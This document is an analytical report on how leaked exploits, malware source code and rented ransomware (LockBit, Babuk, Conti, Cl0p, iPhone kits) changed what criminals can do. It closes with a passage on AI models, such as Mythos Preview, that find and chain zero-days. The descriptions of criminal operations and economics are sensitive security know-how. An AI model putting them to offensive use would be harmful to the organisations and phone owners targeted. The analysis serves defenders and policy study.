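Li and colleagues show that people rarely repair the code they copy. They checked the 20 specimens that reused the most code from Mydoom, an old email worm, for two common programming mistakes. Half contained both mistakes, compared with 6 per cent of all the C and C++ specimens. Malware built from Mirai's code has also kept some of its faults. APNIC's *Preparing for the next large-scale IoT botnet attack* (2021) reports that only 7 per cent of the device malware in one study looked up its control servers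 by name, apparently because a bug in Mirai's published code garbled the requests.

These cases suggest that superficial copies are probably the large majority and substantial improvements a small minority. Most of the LockBit copies changed only settings or the ransom note. Of the five Babuk relatives in SentinelOne's detailed comparison, three made modest changes. The other two were clearly more mature, but their origin is in doubt. Among the Zeus successors, Citadel was a real improvement, and at least one Mirai variant could infect many devices the original could not. Any percentage would be a guess, because researchers name and describe the unusual variants and leave most of the others in a database.

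A few improvements can matter more than hundreds of copies, though. One programmer added the router exploit to Mirai, and the number of infected devices doubled. Citadel's developers fixed the bugs in Zeus, and every customer got the better version. But a simple copy can also do great harm, as it did in the attack on Dyn.

### What defenders gained

Researchers could read the leaked code too. They released a free decryption tool for Babuk about two months after the leak, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. LockBit 3.0 was difficult to analyse because its developers had protected the finished ransomware against inspection, but they had left the builder unprotected. Kaspersky learned from the builder how LockBit stored its settings, and could then extract the settings from samples found in real attacks. The settings sometimes contained passwords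 that identified the victim.

Copied faults can also help victims. The security company Calif found an encryption bug in samples from the leaked LockBit builder that let the company recover some files without paying a ransom. Newer variants no longer had the bug. Calif also found a design flaw that could destroy data permanently, so some victims could lose files even if they paid.

Copied code can be hard to detect. Li and colleagues found malware that reused functions from a 2009 program without renaming them, and more than 70 antivirus engines missed it. According to Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, the ransomware leaks since 2021 have also made attackers harder to identify and brought in new gangs that needed little knowledge to start.

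The spread of LockBit's builder also made a police operation less effective. In February 2024 police from 10 countries seized LockBit's servers and obtained decryption keys for many of its victims. Kaspersky tried the resulting decryption tools on files from its own cases and found that they could not help victims of independent attackers who had used the leaked builder. Those attackers had generated their own keys and never shared them with LockBit, so the keys were not on the seized servers.

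A leak can be anything from a nuisance to a disaster for the original gang. SentinelOne says the leak crippled Babuk, although the gang was probably already in trouble if its own developer was publishing its code. Anna-senpai planned to hide among copycats, but investigators identified Mirai's three creators, who pleaded guilty and agreed to help the FBI in return for lighter sentences.

LockBit survived the leak of its builder, though its reputation suffered. The group forbade attacks in Russia and other former Soviet states, and when rivals used the builder there, LockBit's operators had to explain on criminal forums that they were not responsible. They kept releasing new versions, and LockBit still came first in Cisco Talos's ranking of ransomware groups for 2024. The next year it fell to 35th, a drop that Talos's *Ransomware in 2025* attributes to police pressure.

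The database leak of May 2025 probably hurt LockBit more than the builder leak had, because criminals who rent ransomware need to trust its owners to keep their dealings secret. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues have since used the database to study how the gang worked. LockBit survived the leak. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* lists LockBit 5.0 among the groups whose activity had surged, though Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* had called the leak LockBit's "final blow".

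## Ransomware as a service

Most criminals who used LockBit did not need the leaked builder, because the gang rented its ransomware to any hacker it accepted as an affiliate. Rental spreads a capability without a leak, giving the customer working ransomware, a website for threatening to publish victims' data, and someone to ask for help. Data that police took from the gang's servers show that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks with LockBit's service between June 2022 and February 2024, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

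### Who does what

An extortion often begins with an access broker, who sells a way into a company's network. The broker has to know how to find badly protected remote-login systems, or where to get passwords that malware has stolen from employees' computers. Brokers don't need to know anything about encryption or extortion.

The buyer, called an affiliate, does most of the hacking. Affiliates gain privileges, move between machines, copy out valuable files and run the ransomware. This takes practice, but much of it relies on ordinary administration tools. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, saw attackers move between machines in 76 per cent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. They still did so largely through the remote-access features that a company's own staff use, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

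The developers write the ransomware and run the panel where affiliates build copies and talk to victims. They must program well and keep servers online, but they don't have to break into companies. Check Point Research reports that The Gentlemen, a service that appeared in mid-2025, offers versions for Windows, Linux, BSD and network storage devices. Affiliates can therefore encrypt systems that they couldn't write ransomware for themselves.

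Affiliates then typically negotiate with the victim themselves through the panel, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti gang. They need to write clearly and judge what the victim can afford. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes affiliates who found this out from the stolen files, citing one victim's bank balance and telling others that their insurance would cover the ransom. Much of the rest was routine, with affiliates repeating the same offers of a free test decryption and the same threats to publish data.

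Finally, a launderer turns the cryptocurrency into money that is safe to spend. This takes contacts and knowledge of exchanges, but no hacking. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, about a fifth of the world total. Ransomware gangs can use this laundering industry, which already serves other criminals.

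One person may do several of these jobs, but nobody has to be good at all of them. Of the Atlantic Council's five pillars, an affiliate rents the malware, some of the command and control, and some support, but still has to manage the operation.

### Where a $1 million ransom goes

If a victim pays $1 million and the developers take 20 per cent, the developers get $200,000 and the affiliate gets $800,000. This split is realistic. Castaño and colleagues traced LockBit payments on the blockchain and found that the gang's own addresses received between 19 and 20 per cent each time.

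The affiliate also had to buy access. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites a finding by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that the average price had fallen from about $1,400 to $439. At that price, the affiliate keeps $799,561. The security training organisation SANS gives a higher average of $671 for 2025 and notes that access to large companies costs more. Even $10,000, however, would be only 1 per cent of the ransom. A launderer charging 10 per cent of the affiliate's share would take $80,000, far more than the price of access.

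Most ransoms are much smaller. The median payment in 2025 was nearly $60,000, according to Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. An affiliate would keep about $48,000 of that, enough to buy access to 109 companies at the average price, even if the other 108 paid nothing. The price of access keeps hardly anyone out, so an affiliate's income depends mostly on turning access into a payment.

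### Conti's manual and chats

In August 2021 a Conti affiliate posted the gang's training material on a Russian-language forum, complaining of being paid only $1,500 while the bosses made millions. The manual gave step-by-step instructions for operating inside a victim's network, including how to use Cobalt Strike. Cisco Talos translated it and judged it detailed enough for even amateurs to carry out destructive attacks. Conti was thus giving its affiliates training, which usually doesn't come with leaked tools.

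The affiliate's complaint also fits CISA's assessment that Conti probably paid the people who deployed its ransomware a wage instead of a share of the ransom. Conti was therefore not quite a typical rental service, although people often describe it as one.

About 168,000 of the Conti gang's chat messages leaked in early 2022. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026) sums up earlier research on them, which found a business-like hierarchy with leaders and specialised roles. Krebs on Security reported that departments had their own budgets and that low-ranking employees earned roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a month. People with ordinary IT skills could do one of these jobs without being able to run an extortion campaign.

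A ransomware business no longer needs many employees. The ransomware group The Gentlemen ranked third by number of victims in the first quarter of 2026, and its internal database leaked that May. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that the database exposed nine accounts. One person built the ransomware and the panel, ran the servers and managed the payouts. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* concludes that it now takes very little to build a top-three ransomware business.

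On the scale of organisations described earlier, sustaining campaigns takes 30 to 100 people. The group's small core may have managed this by renting out its ransomware, since affiliates add labour without joining the organisation. The nine accounts may not include every affiliate. The members were also not beginners. They followed newly published flaws and assessed which ones were worth using.

### How LockBit's customers fared

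The best evidence about affiliates' skill comes from the data that police seized from LockBit in February 2024.

| LockBit affiliates up to February 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified by police | 194 | 100% |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with at least one victim | 119 | 61% |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

Up to 114 affiliates, or 59 per cent, therefore earned nothing, although the National Crime Agency says they had paid thousands to join. Some may have joined too recently to earn anything. The agency was also trying to ruin LockBit's reputation among criminals, so it had a reason to publicise the failures. An affiliate can also be a group. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* cites a slightly lower count of 187 "groups and individuals". Even so, renting what was then the leading ransomware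 did not make most customers successful.

A few affiliates were very active. One stayed with LockBit and built 127 more attacks after the group announced that it had expelled the affiliate for attacking a children's hospital in December 2022. This affiliate negotiated with 50 victims, while the average among affiliates who negotiated at all was about 18.

The database that leaked in May 2025 covers the previous four and a half months, when LockBit was weaker and selling a basic membership for $777. Castaño and colleagues counted 75 users. The gang had labelled 62 of them "newbie" and only five "verified". Some users chose passwords as weak as "Lockbit123". In many of the 208 negotiation chats, the victim never replied.

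Nineteen of the payment addresses that affiliates gave victims in these chats received money. They received about 6.8 bitcoin in total, very roughly $600,000 at the time, or a little over $30,000 per address on average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a similar average payout for LockBit's affiliates in 2024. The total could support a few successful affiliates, but it was very little for 75 users to share. The more capable affiliates had probably left by then, so these users are a poor guide to the customers of a healthy service.

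The $777 offer wasn't very popular either. Only 12 of the 2,338 bitcoin addresses LockBit generated for the fee ever received money, though applicants could also pay in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

### More victims, but not more money

Ransomware payments were flat from 2024 to 2025, according to Chainalysis. Its first count was $813 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025. It later raised the 2024 figure to $892 million, and it expected the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identified more payments. Attacks claimed by ransomware gangs grew by 50 per cent in 2025. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 72.2 in 2023, 63.8 in 2024 and 28.8 in 2025.

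In 2026 the number of victims listed on the gangs' websites reached a new record. The table combines Check Point's counts, taken from Check Point Research and Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026), with the payments in Coveware's own cases.

| Quarter of 2026 | Victims listed | Active groups | Share of ten largest groups | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
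| First | 2,122 | – | 71% | $681,000 | $300,000 |
| Second | 2,139 | 91 | 58% | $1,881,000 | $150,000 |
| Third | 2,830 | 117 | 49% | $1,025,000 | $400,000 |

A separate count by the research site Comparitech also found a record, with 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Coveware's payment figures are a less reliable guide to the trend, because a handful of very large ransoms raised the second quarter's average. The share of its clients who paid fell to a record low that quarter. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) reports that this share rose slightly in the third quarter, though nearly 80 per cent of incidents still ended without payment.

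Payment rates vary greatly with who is in the sample. In Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026*, 48 per cent of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted said they paid, about the same as in the previous four years. Victims whose data was copied but not encrypted have less reason to pay, and just 15 per cent of those among Coveware's clients did so in the second quarter.

If claimed attacks grew by half in 2025 while total payments stayed flat, the gangs' income per claimed victim fell by about a third. An influx of less skilled attackers would have this effect, because they would pick victims who can't pay much, leave backups intact or threaten to publish unimportant files.

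But gangs mostly list victims who refuse to pay, which could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose they attack 1,000 companies and list every one that refuses. If 63.8 per cent pay, 362 companies appear on the websites. If 28.8 per cent pay, 712 do, nearly twice as many from the same number of attacks. The count can therefore rise partly because fewer victims pay. This example doesn't estimate how many attacks took place, because gangs don't list everyone who refuses and Chainalysis's payment rates may not apply to all victims.

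Victims who hire Coveware also increasingly doubt that paying for silence works, and police found that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete. Some gangs also pad their lists of victims. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that most of the victims the group DeadLock published in the third quarter seem to have come from older attacks.

Attackers who go for volume can also be good at getting paid. In the summer of 2025, the Akira gang used a single vulnerability to attack a record number of companies. It asked for less than most gangs, but Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) finds that this approach gets a higher than average share of victims to pay.

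The growing number of groups is slightly better evidence of new entrants. In the third quarter of 2026, 42 groups claimed victims for the first time, and police arrested a 16-year-old suspected of operating a service called KillSec. But a new group may be run by an experienced attacker. In Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*, 47 of 85 groups had listed fewer than ten victims, which the company takes as a sign that affiliates were leaving the established services to work alone. The market statistics are consistent with an influx of unskilled newcomers, but LockBit's own records are much stronger evidence that unskilled people rent ransomware.

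### The supplier as a point of control

An affiliate needs the developers to build ransomware for each new victim, run the negotiation site and usually provide the decryption key that the victim is paying for. The developers can therefore cut off an affiliate, whereas nobody can withdraw a leaked exploit or choose who uses it.

Developers can therefore refuse a customer. LockBit labelled one user in the leaked database a scammer and paused several other accounts. It also banned attacks on Russian targets, so when two affiliates' victims turned out to be Russian or Russian-speaking, the administrator stepped in and offered free decryption, which the victims said did not work. But as the children's hospital case shows, a gang that depends on its affiliates' earnings has little reason to expel a productive affiliate, so its rules protect the public only when they also protect the gang.

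Developers can also cheat their customers. In March 2024 the ransomware service ALPHV received $22 million from Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. The affiliate behind the attack complained that it never got a share, and ALPHV shut down. A new service, RansomHub, attracted affiliates by letting them collect the ransom themselves and pass on 10 per cent. Even honest developers can fail their customers. Sophos' *LockBit in action* describes affiliates complaining about poor support while LockBit's website lacked the storage to publish all the data the group claimed to have.

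For defenders, the greatest advantage of ransomware as a service over a leaked file is that police can seize the supplier's servers. When the National Crime Agency took over LockBit's servers, it obtained the source code, the system for building attacks and records of the affiliates. Affiliates who logged in saw a police message addressing them by user name. The agency eventually had more than 2,500 decryption keys to offer victims.

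This control weakens when attackers no longer need ransomware. The Silent Ransom Group, whose internal chats leaked in 2026, has largely stopped encrypting files. Its members phone staff at law firms while posing as IT support, steal confidential documents and demand money to keep them private. In some cases they have walked into the office and persuaded employees to let them use a computer. These attacks require people who are good at deception and somewhere to publish the documents, but they don't depend on a ransomware developer who could cut the group off.

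### What LockBit's affiliates did next

By May 2024 LockBit was down to 69 active affiliates, and its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent. The National Crime Agency thought that less sophisticated affiliates were carrying out the remaining attacks, with less effect. The drop in active affiliates was smaller than the agency's comparison with the 194 identified before the takedown suggests, because those 194 were counted over about two years and must include people who had already left.

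Castaño and colleagues found at least seven user names in the database leaked in 2025 that appeared to belong to members of the old platform. Many other members probably joined rival services, taking their skills and any access they had bought with them. Affiliates can easily change services. One moved from RansomHub to LockBit halfway through an extortion and brought the stolen data along, which confused the victim, who thought RansomHub was responsible. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware Cyber Threat Insights Report* (2026) predicts that several of today's large services would be ready to take in one another's affiliates if any of them disappeared overnight.

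The takedown thus did lasting damage to LockBit and much less to the people who had rented from it. Chainalysis found that the gang's revenue fell by almost 80 per cent. Total ransomware payments in 2024 were also well below the previous year's total of more than $1.1 billion, but ALPHV closed in the same period, so LockBit's takedown can't explain all of that reduction. LockBit later resurged, but it listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and had dropped out of the ten largest groups by the third. Researchers quoted by Pogorelec suggest that its former affiliates had found new partners and saw no reason to return.

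## Whether the leaks raised criminals' ceiling or only their floor

An affiliate who left LockBit lost the ransomware they had rented but kept their own skills. In every case so far, it is harder to determine what criminals could do after they lost the tool or a patch made it useless. The table compares the seven cases, using one well-documented example for any case that covers many tools.

| Case | Route | Delay before criminal use | Patch at that time | First new users | Skill still needed | How long the advantage lasted |
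|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Public leak | Days | Out for a month | Criminals, then North Korea and Russia | Adding a payload | Months at full strength, years on neglected machines |
| Hive, the CIA's control platform | Public leak | Nearly five years | Not applicable | One unidentified group | A way in, some programming | No visible advantage |
| Coruna, an iPhone kit | Probably theft and resale | About ten months after the first known attack | Out for nearly two years | A surveillance customer, then suspected Russian spies | Attracting visitors, emptying wallets | Continuing on phones without updates |
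| Metasploit's BlueKeep module | Deliberate release | Seven weeks or less | Out for four to five months | Cryptocurrency miners | Matching settings to each target | Little visible gain |
| Cobalt Strike | Cracked licences | Unknown, a few years at most | Not applicable | Skilled gangs and spies | A way in, knowledge of networks | About a decade, weaker since 2023 |
| Babuk's source code | Leak by a member | About a year | Not applicable | Smaller ransomware gangs | A way in, some programming | Years |
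| LockBit's service | Rental | None | Not applicable | Affiliates | Breaking in, negotiating | Until police seized the servers |

The delays are measured from different starting points, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Criminals took days to adopt an exploit that worked on its own and could deliver malware they already had. They took a year or more to adopt tools that had to fit into a longer operation, if they adopted them at all.

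### The case that only the floor rose

With few exceptions, criminals used leaked exploits against flaws that already had a patch. Hacking Team's Flash exploits are the clearest exception, and Adobe fixed the first of them within days. An exploit for a patched flaw works on people who neglect their updates, and they were easy victims before the leak too. iVerify made a similar point to Starks about its iPhone detections, saying that indiscriminate attacks tend to hit people who pay less attention to security, while chief executives probably update their devices regularly.

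Criminals also ignored tools that took training to use, such as the NSA's DanderSpritz framework, unless the tools came with manuals and support, as Cobalt Strike did.

The criminals also did little to develop the exploits they obtained. Even P7, the improved DarkSword variant that Schwarzenbach describes, depends on the original flaws. Even the suspected Russian spies left their copy mostly unchanged. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, in *Inside DarkSword*, describe finding the browser exploit on a server linked to the group, with the original variable names and comments still in place.

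*DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) calls Coruna and DarkSword two of the most capable iPhone exploit kits ever seen. The DeadTag operators' own contribution was to buy up expired domains, a clever idea that required no knowledge of iPhones.

Smeets's work on military cyber commands helps explain the pattern. Many governments give a new command money, premises and legal authority but still struggle to build a useful force, because exploits are only one of the things it needs and they go out of date the fastest. A gang that picks up a leaked exploit therefore has the part it will need to replace first, but lacks the people who could replace it.

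The best criminals may have had little room to improve. If RAND's experts were right that crime syndicates can find their own zero-days, a leaked Windows exploit mainly let other criminals catch up for a few months.

### What criminals could not do before

The iPhone kits are hard to fit into this account. In September 2025 Apple's security engineers wrote that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). The only attacks they saw on the operating system itself came from mercenary spyware, whose exploit chains cost millions of dollars and targeted very few people. Less than four months later, Google found Coruna on fake finance sites that attacked any vulnerable iPhone.

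Apple was announcing a new defence at the time and had an incentive to describe its record favourably. "Successful" and "widespread" are also open to interpretation. Still, there is no well-documented earlier case of criminals taking over ordinary iPhones in bulk. Thieves who wanted somebody's wallet had to trick the owner into giving up a password or installing a fake app. With Coruna or DarkSword, they only needed the owner to visit a web page. Smalley reports that both kits give an attacker as much control over the phone as Pegasus does, including control of its microphone and camera.

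The attacks also became fairly common. iVerify's Rocky Cole told Smalley that an average Fortune 500 company has about 65 infections a year. This looks like an extrapolation, since finding 65 infections would take about 93,000 scans at the firm's rate of 0.7 per 1,000. The exact number deserves little weight, but even a tenth as many infections by criminals would have been remarkable in 2024.

The worms of 2017 are weaker evidence that leaks raised criminals' ceiling. States launched both WannaCry and NotPetya, although Baram suggested a year later that stolen tools might shift power towards weaker actors, including non-state ones, who could then cause damage around the world. The largest well-documented criminal use of EternalBlue was Smominru, a cryptocurrency-mining network of more than half a million machines, and criminals had probably built a bigger network before. Conficker, which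 most researchers blame on a criminal gang, infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008 through a flaw Microsoft had just patched. EternalBlue thus gave many criminals an ability that a few of the best had already shown, whereas the iPhone kits seem to have given them a new one.

Coruna and DarkSword raised criminals' ceiling, if that means the most a group can do today. The gain may not last, because a group that relies entirely on other people's exploits loses the added capability when those exploits stop working. To keep it, criminals would have to replace the exploits that Apple's fixes disable.

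### Whether criminals can renew an exploit

DarkSword suits this test unusually well because Apple fixed the six flaws it exploits in stages. The table applies the fix dates in Help Net Security's *DarkSword* to successive versions of iOS 26. It assumes that iOS 26.0, released in September 2025, already included Apple's fix from that July.

| Version | Released | DarkSword's flaws still open | What an attacker has to replace |
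|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.0 | September 2025 | Five | Nothing, beyond adapting the code |
| iOS 26.1 | November 2025 | Three | The kernel exploits |
| iOS 26.2 | December 2025 | One | The kernel and browser exploits |
| iOS 26.3 | February 2026 | None | Everything |

A criminal kit that works on iOS 26.0 therefore shows that somebody has maintained it competently, but one that works on 26.1 shows that somebody has found or bought a new way into the kernel, and each later version is a harder test.

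The DarkSword variant described by EconoTimes may not be evidence of renewal, even though it seems to have passed the 26.1 test. The two version ranges it covers end at 18.7.2 and 26.1, the releases in which Apple fixed the two kernel flaws. Most likely, the analysis or the kit's own version check counted the release with the fix as the last vulnerable one. If so, the variant works only on versions that still have the original flaws.

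It is still unclear whether SilkPath and GhostWave, the two kits named in the exposed source code of the MoldyRoost advertising operation, show that the leaks raised criminals' ceiling. Antipov (2026), in *Эсплойты уровня спецслужб пошли в тираж для охоты за кошельками пользователей Iphone*, reports that the researchers could not confirm any successful attack on iOS 26, but recovered the developers' change history from 27 October to 4 November 2026. Comments in Chinese discuss trouble with sending stolen data and updates to cryptocurrency apps. Antipov does not mention finding flaws.

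In other parts of the operation, the criminals had made the exploits more likely to reach a suitable phone. If an attack failed in the browser built into another app, a script tried to move the visitor to Safari. Some pages showed a fake security check that kept people waiting while the exploit ran. Whoever wrote these features knew how the exploits behaved in use, but writing an exploit requires much more knowledge. Nine days of history from one server is a small sample, though, and a separate exploit team would probably keep its work elsewhere.

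If one of the new kits works, we would still need to know who made it. Customers of exploit developers seem to use whichever version they are given. SecurityWeek reports that the suspected Russian group's copy of DarkSword covered iOS 18.4 to 18.6, while the copies used by PARS Defense and the unidentified group UNC6748 also covered 18.7. Yet Google first saw the suspected Russian group using DarkSword in December 2025, after it had seen the other two use it.

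Criminals might be in the same position. Antipov says it is unclear whether one team runs all of MoldyRoost or several operators rent access to ready-made tools. If a supplier keeps a rented kit up to date, its customers' ceiling stays higher while they pay, even if none of them learns to write an exploit. They would depend on the supplier much as LockBit's affiliates depended on LockBit, and police could target it in the same way.

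### Cl0p's zero-days and the money behind them

Money could also have raised the ceiling without leaks. The best example is Cl0p, an extortion group that has repeatedly used zero-days to steal data from many organisations at once. According to Google, Cl0p's website for publishing stolen data dates from 2020 and was first used in ordinary ransomware attacks, which Google attributed to a criminal group called FIN11. Most of the later victims seem to come from attacks on managed file transfer software, which companies use to exchange large or confidential files. A single flaw in such a product can expose the files of every company that runs it.

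The Hacker News (2025) lists four of these products: Accellion's file transfer appliance, GoAnywhere, MOVEit and Cleo. The Accellion attacks began at the end of 2020. Arete dates the GoAnywhere and MOVEit campaigns to 2023 and the Cleo campaign to 2024, and describes a yearly pattern of exploiting one high-impact flaw against many victims. Arete has also seen fewer individual Cl0p incidents since 2023, so the group may have largely stopped attacking companies one at a time. The MOVEit campaign was the largest, with more than 2,000 organisations believed to be affected, according to Assured (2025).

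In 2025 the attackers turned to Oracle E-Business Suite, which large organisations use to run their finances and other operations. CyberScoop's *Dozens of Oracle customers impacted by Clop data theft for extortion campaign* reports that they were exploiting a zero-day by 9 August. That gave them about seven weeks to steal data before Google began tracking the extortion campaign on 29 September. SecurityBrief Asia's *CL0P hackers exploited Oracle EBS zero-day for data extortion* (2025) reports that they may have combined as many as five flaws to get in without a password. They also used a custom set of implants that loaded in several stages.

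The same people probably carried out the Oracle attacks. The extortion messages used Cl0p's contact addresses, the malware resembled the Cleo campaign's, and FIN11 had previously used one of the accounts involved. But Cl0p's tools are not exclusive to FIN11, and Google had not formally attributed the attacks, according to Security Affairs' *Google, Mandiant expose malware and zero-day behind Oracle EBS extortion*.

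Nobody has publicly shown whether Cl0p finds its zero-days or buys them. The investigations firm Kroll found signs in old server logs that the group had been experimenting with MOVEit in July 2021, nearly two years before it attacked. That suggests Cl0p worked patiently on one product, though it might also have bought the exploit and spent a long time testing it. The group attacked four file transfer products in a row, which suggests that it has researchers who specialise in such software or a regular supplier who does. In the Oracle case, a rival criminal group posted exploit code on Telegram in early October 2025, so one group may have got the exploit from the other.

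Cl0p could afford to buy hacking tools. Coveware estimated in 2023 that the group would earn $75 million to $100 million from its MOVEit campaign alone, at least seven times the largest budget that RAND assumes for an operation by a leading cyber-capable institution (OC4).

However Cl0p gets its exploits, about a year after a vendor fixes one flaw, the group returns with another. The users of leaked exploits have not yet done this. None of Cl0p's exploits is known to come from a leaked state tool, so the best evidence that criminals' ceiling has risen has little to do with leaks.

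It is less clear that money was the cause. Cl0p's first zero-day campaign came in the same year as its website and well before MOVEit, so the group may have become rich because it was already skilled. The income could then have helped it stay at that level by paying for researchers, exploits and months of preparation. Most gangs that earned millions from ransomware never ran a series of campaigns like Cl0p's, which also suggests money alone isn't enough.

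Money partly explains how iPhone exploits reached criminals. Cryptocurrency wallets made ordinary people's phones worth breaking into, and somebody presumably paid for Coruna on its way to the thieves. But by August 2026, Antipov had reported seven or eight independent groups using DarkSword. Money can't explain that spread, because the code had been free on GitHub since March and most of those groups would probably never have paid millions of dollars for an exploit chain.

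### A verdict for each kind of capability

| Kind of capability | Effect on ordinary criminals | Effect on the best criminals | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for computers criminals could already attack, such as EternalBlue | Large gain that faded as people patched | Mostly saved work | A criminal worm, built on a leaked exploit, that did as much damage as NotPetya |
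| Exploit chains for targets previously out of reach, such as iPhones | Large gain | Real gain, but only borrowed so far | A working criminal exploit for iOS 26.3 or later |
| Frameworks for use after a break-in, such as Cobalt Strike | Moderate, lasting gain | Convenience and some disguise | Proof that top gangs achieved less after losing it |
| Malware source code and builders | Large gain for gangs without a programmer | Occasional improvements | A count of all copies showing that substantial improvements are common |
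| Rented ransomware | Access to good software, though many still earned nothing | Extra income for the developers, little new skill | Records showing that many beginners became skilled attackers |
| New zero-days, as used by Cl0p | None | Real gain, apparently without a leak | Records showing that Cl0p's exploits came from stolen state research |

Leaks and their commercial equivalents raised the floor in most of these categories. They clearly raised the ceiling only for iPhones, and criminals have not yet shown that they can sustain that level. The conclusion about frameworks is the least certain, because nobody has measured what skilled gangs achieve with and without Cobalt Strike.

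The conclusion about iPhones could change in either direction. If Coruna and DarkSword infections fall sharply as people update, and nothing replaces the kits, the advantage criminals had in 2026 will look temporary, though longer than most. A recovered GhostWave exploit that worked on iOS 26.3 would show that criminals at least had a supplier who could renew their advantage. If its developer also turned out to be a criminal who had learned from the leaked code, the leak would have given criminals the ability to develop new exploits, contradicting the view that leaks raise only the floor.

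### The top tier kept moving

A higher floor doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between criminals and the leading states, because those states improve too. The Windows tools that leaked in 2017 were apparently about four years old by then, so criminals were catching up with what the NSA had several years earlier. Similarly, by the time thieves were using Coruna against iPhones at the end of 2025, customers of at least one surveillance company had DarkSword.

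Criminals still can't get some tools. Smalley notes that the makers of Pegasus and similar commercial spyware sell only to states, and that Pegasus can infect a phone without its owner doing anything, whereas Coruna and DarkSword need the phone to load a web page or an advertisement.

Suppose a gang could attack no iPhones before a leak and can attack one in ten after it, while a leading state goes from seven in ten to nine in ten over the same period. The gang has become far more dangerous to ordinary people, but the gap between it and the state has grown from seven tenths to eight tenths, so this is not tier compression as defined here.

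The time gap seems to have narrowed. Coruna was nearly two years behind Apple's patches when Google found criminals using it, while DarkSword was about six weeks behind when it leaked. Two kits are too few to establish a trend, and DarkSword apparently leaked because somebody made a mistake.

States may also be starting to target people on a scale that used to distinguish criminals. Starks describes Apple sending spyware warnings to a limousine driver in Australia, and to the children of a bus driver and of a stay-at-home mother in Ottawa. iVerify found no obvious reason for anyone to spy on them. A warning does not prove that a phone was infected, and a few odd cases could be mistakes or involve people with connections iVerify didn't know about. But it would make sense for governments to target more people if advertising networks let them do so cheaply.

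New defences could further widen the gap between leading states and criminals. In September 2025 Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which is meant to block attacks on memory-safety flaws. Apple says all known mercenary spyware chains for the iPhone exploit such flaws. If the defence works, exploit chains for new phones will cost more. Leading states can pay the higher price, but most criminals will have to wait for another leak or keep attacking older phones.

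Forced updates also hurt criminals more than states. WhatsApp plans to make iPhone users update iOS and to bar new accounts on vulnerable versions, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026). This could protect many of the phones that criminals can still attack with Coruna and DarkSword, but it won't stop an attacker with a zero-day for the latest version.

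## How leaked model weights differ from leaked exploits

Forced updates work because every exploit depends on particular flaws, which Apple or Microsoft can fix. But anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights can direct the model at any software, and can do so again after the software's maker has fixed the flaws it found. A large model is much harder to run than EternalBlue, though, and it soon falls behind better models.

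### Many flaws instead of one

The best public evidence about such a model comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which the American AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but chose not to release. During testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's hacking ability came from training in programming, reasoning and autonomous work rather than in hacking itself, so any company that builds a good enough programming model may end up with one that can hack.

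Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before anything similar became widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for this caution. They were most concerned that it could turn flaws into partial exploits and then join these into a complete attack chain. The criminals who use Coruna and DarkSword have not shown that they can do this for themselves.

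*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead. Part of the disagreement over whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities arose because some testers compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of the model, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

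The evidence that the model is much better at finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the rise must come from people searching more. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

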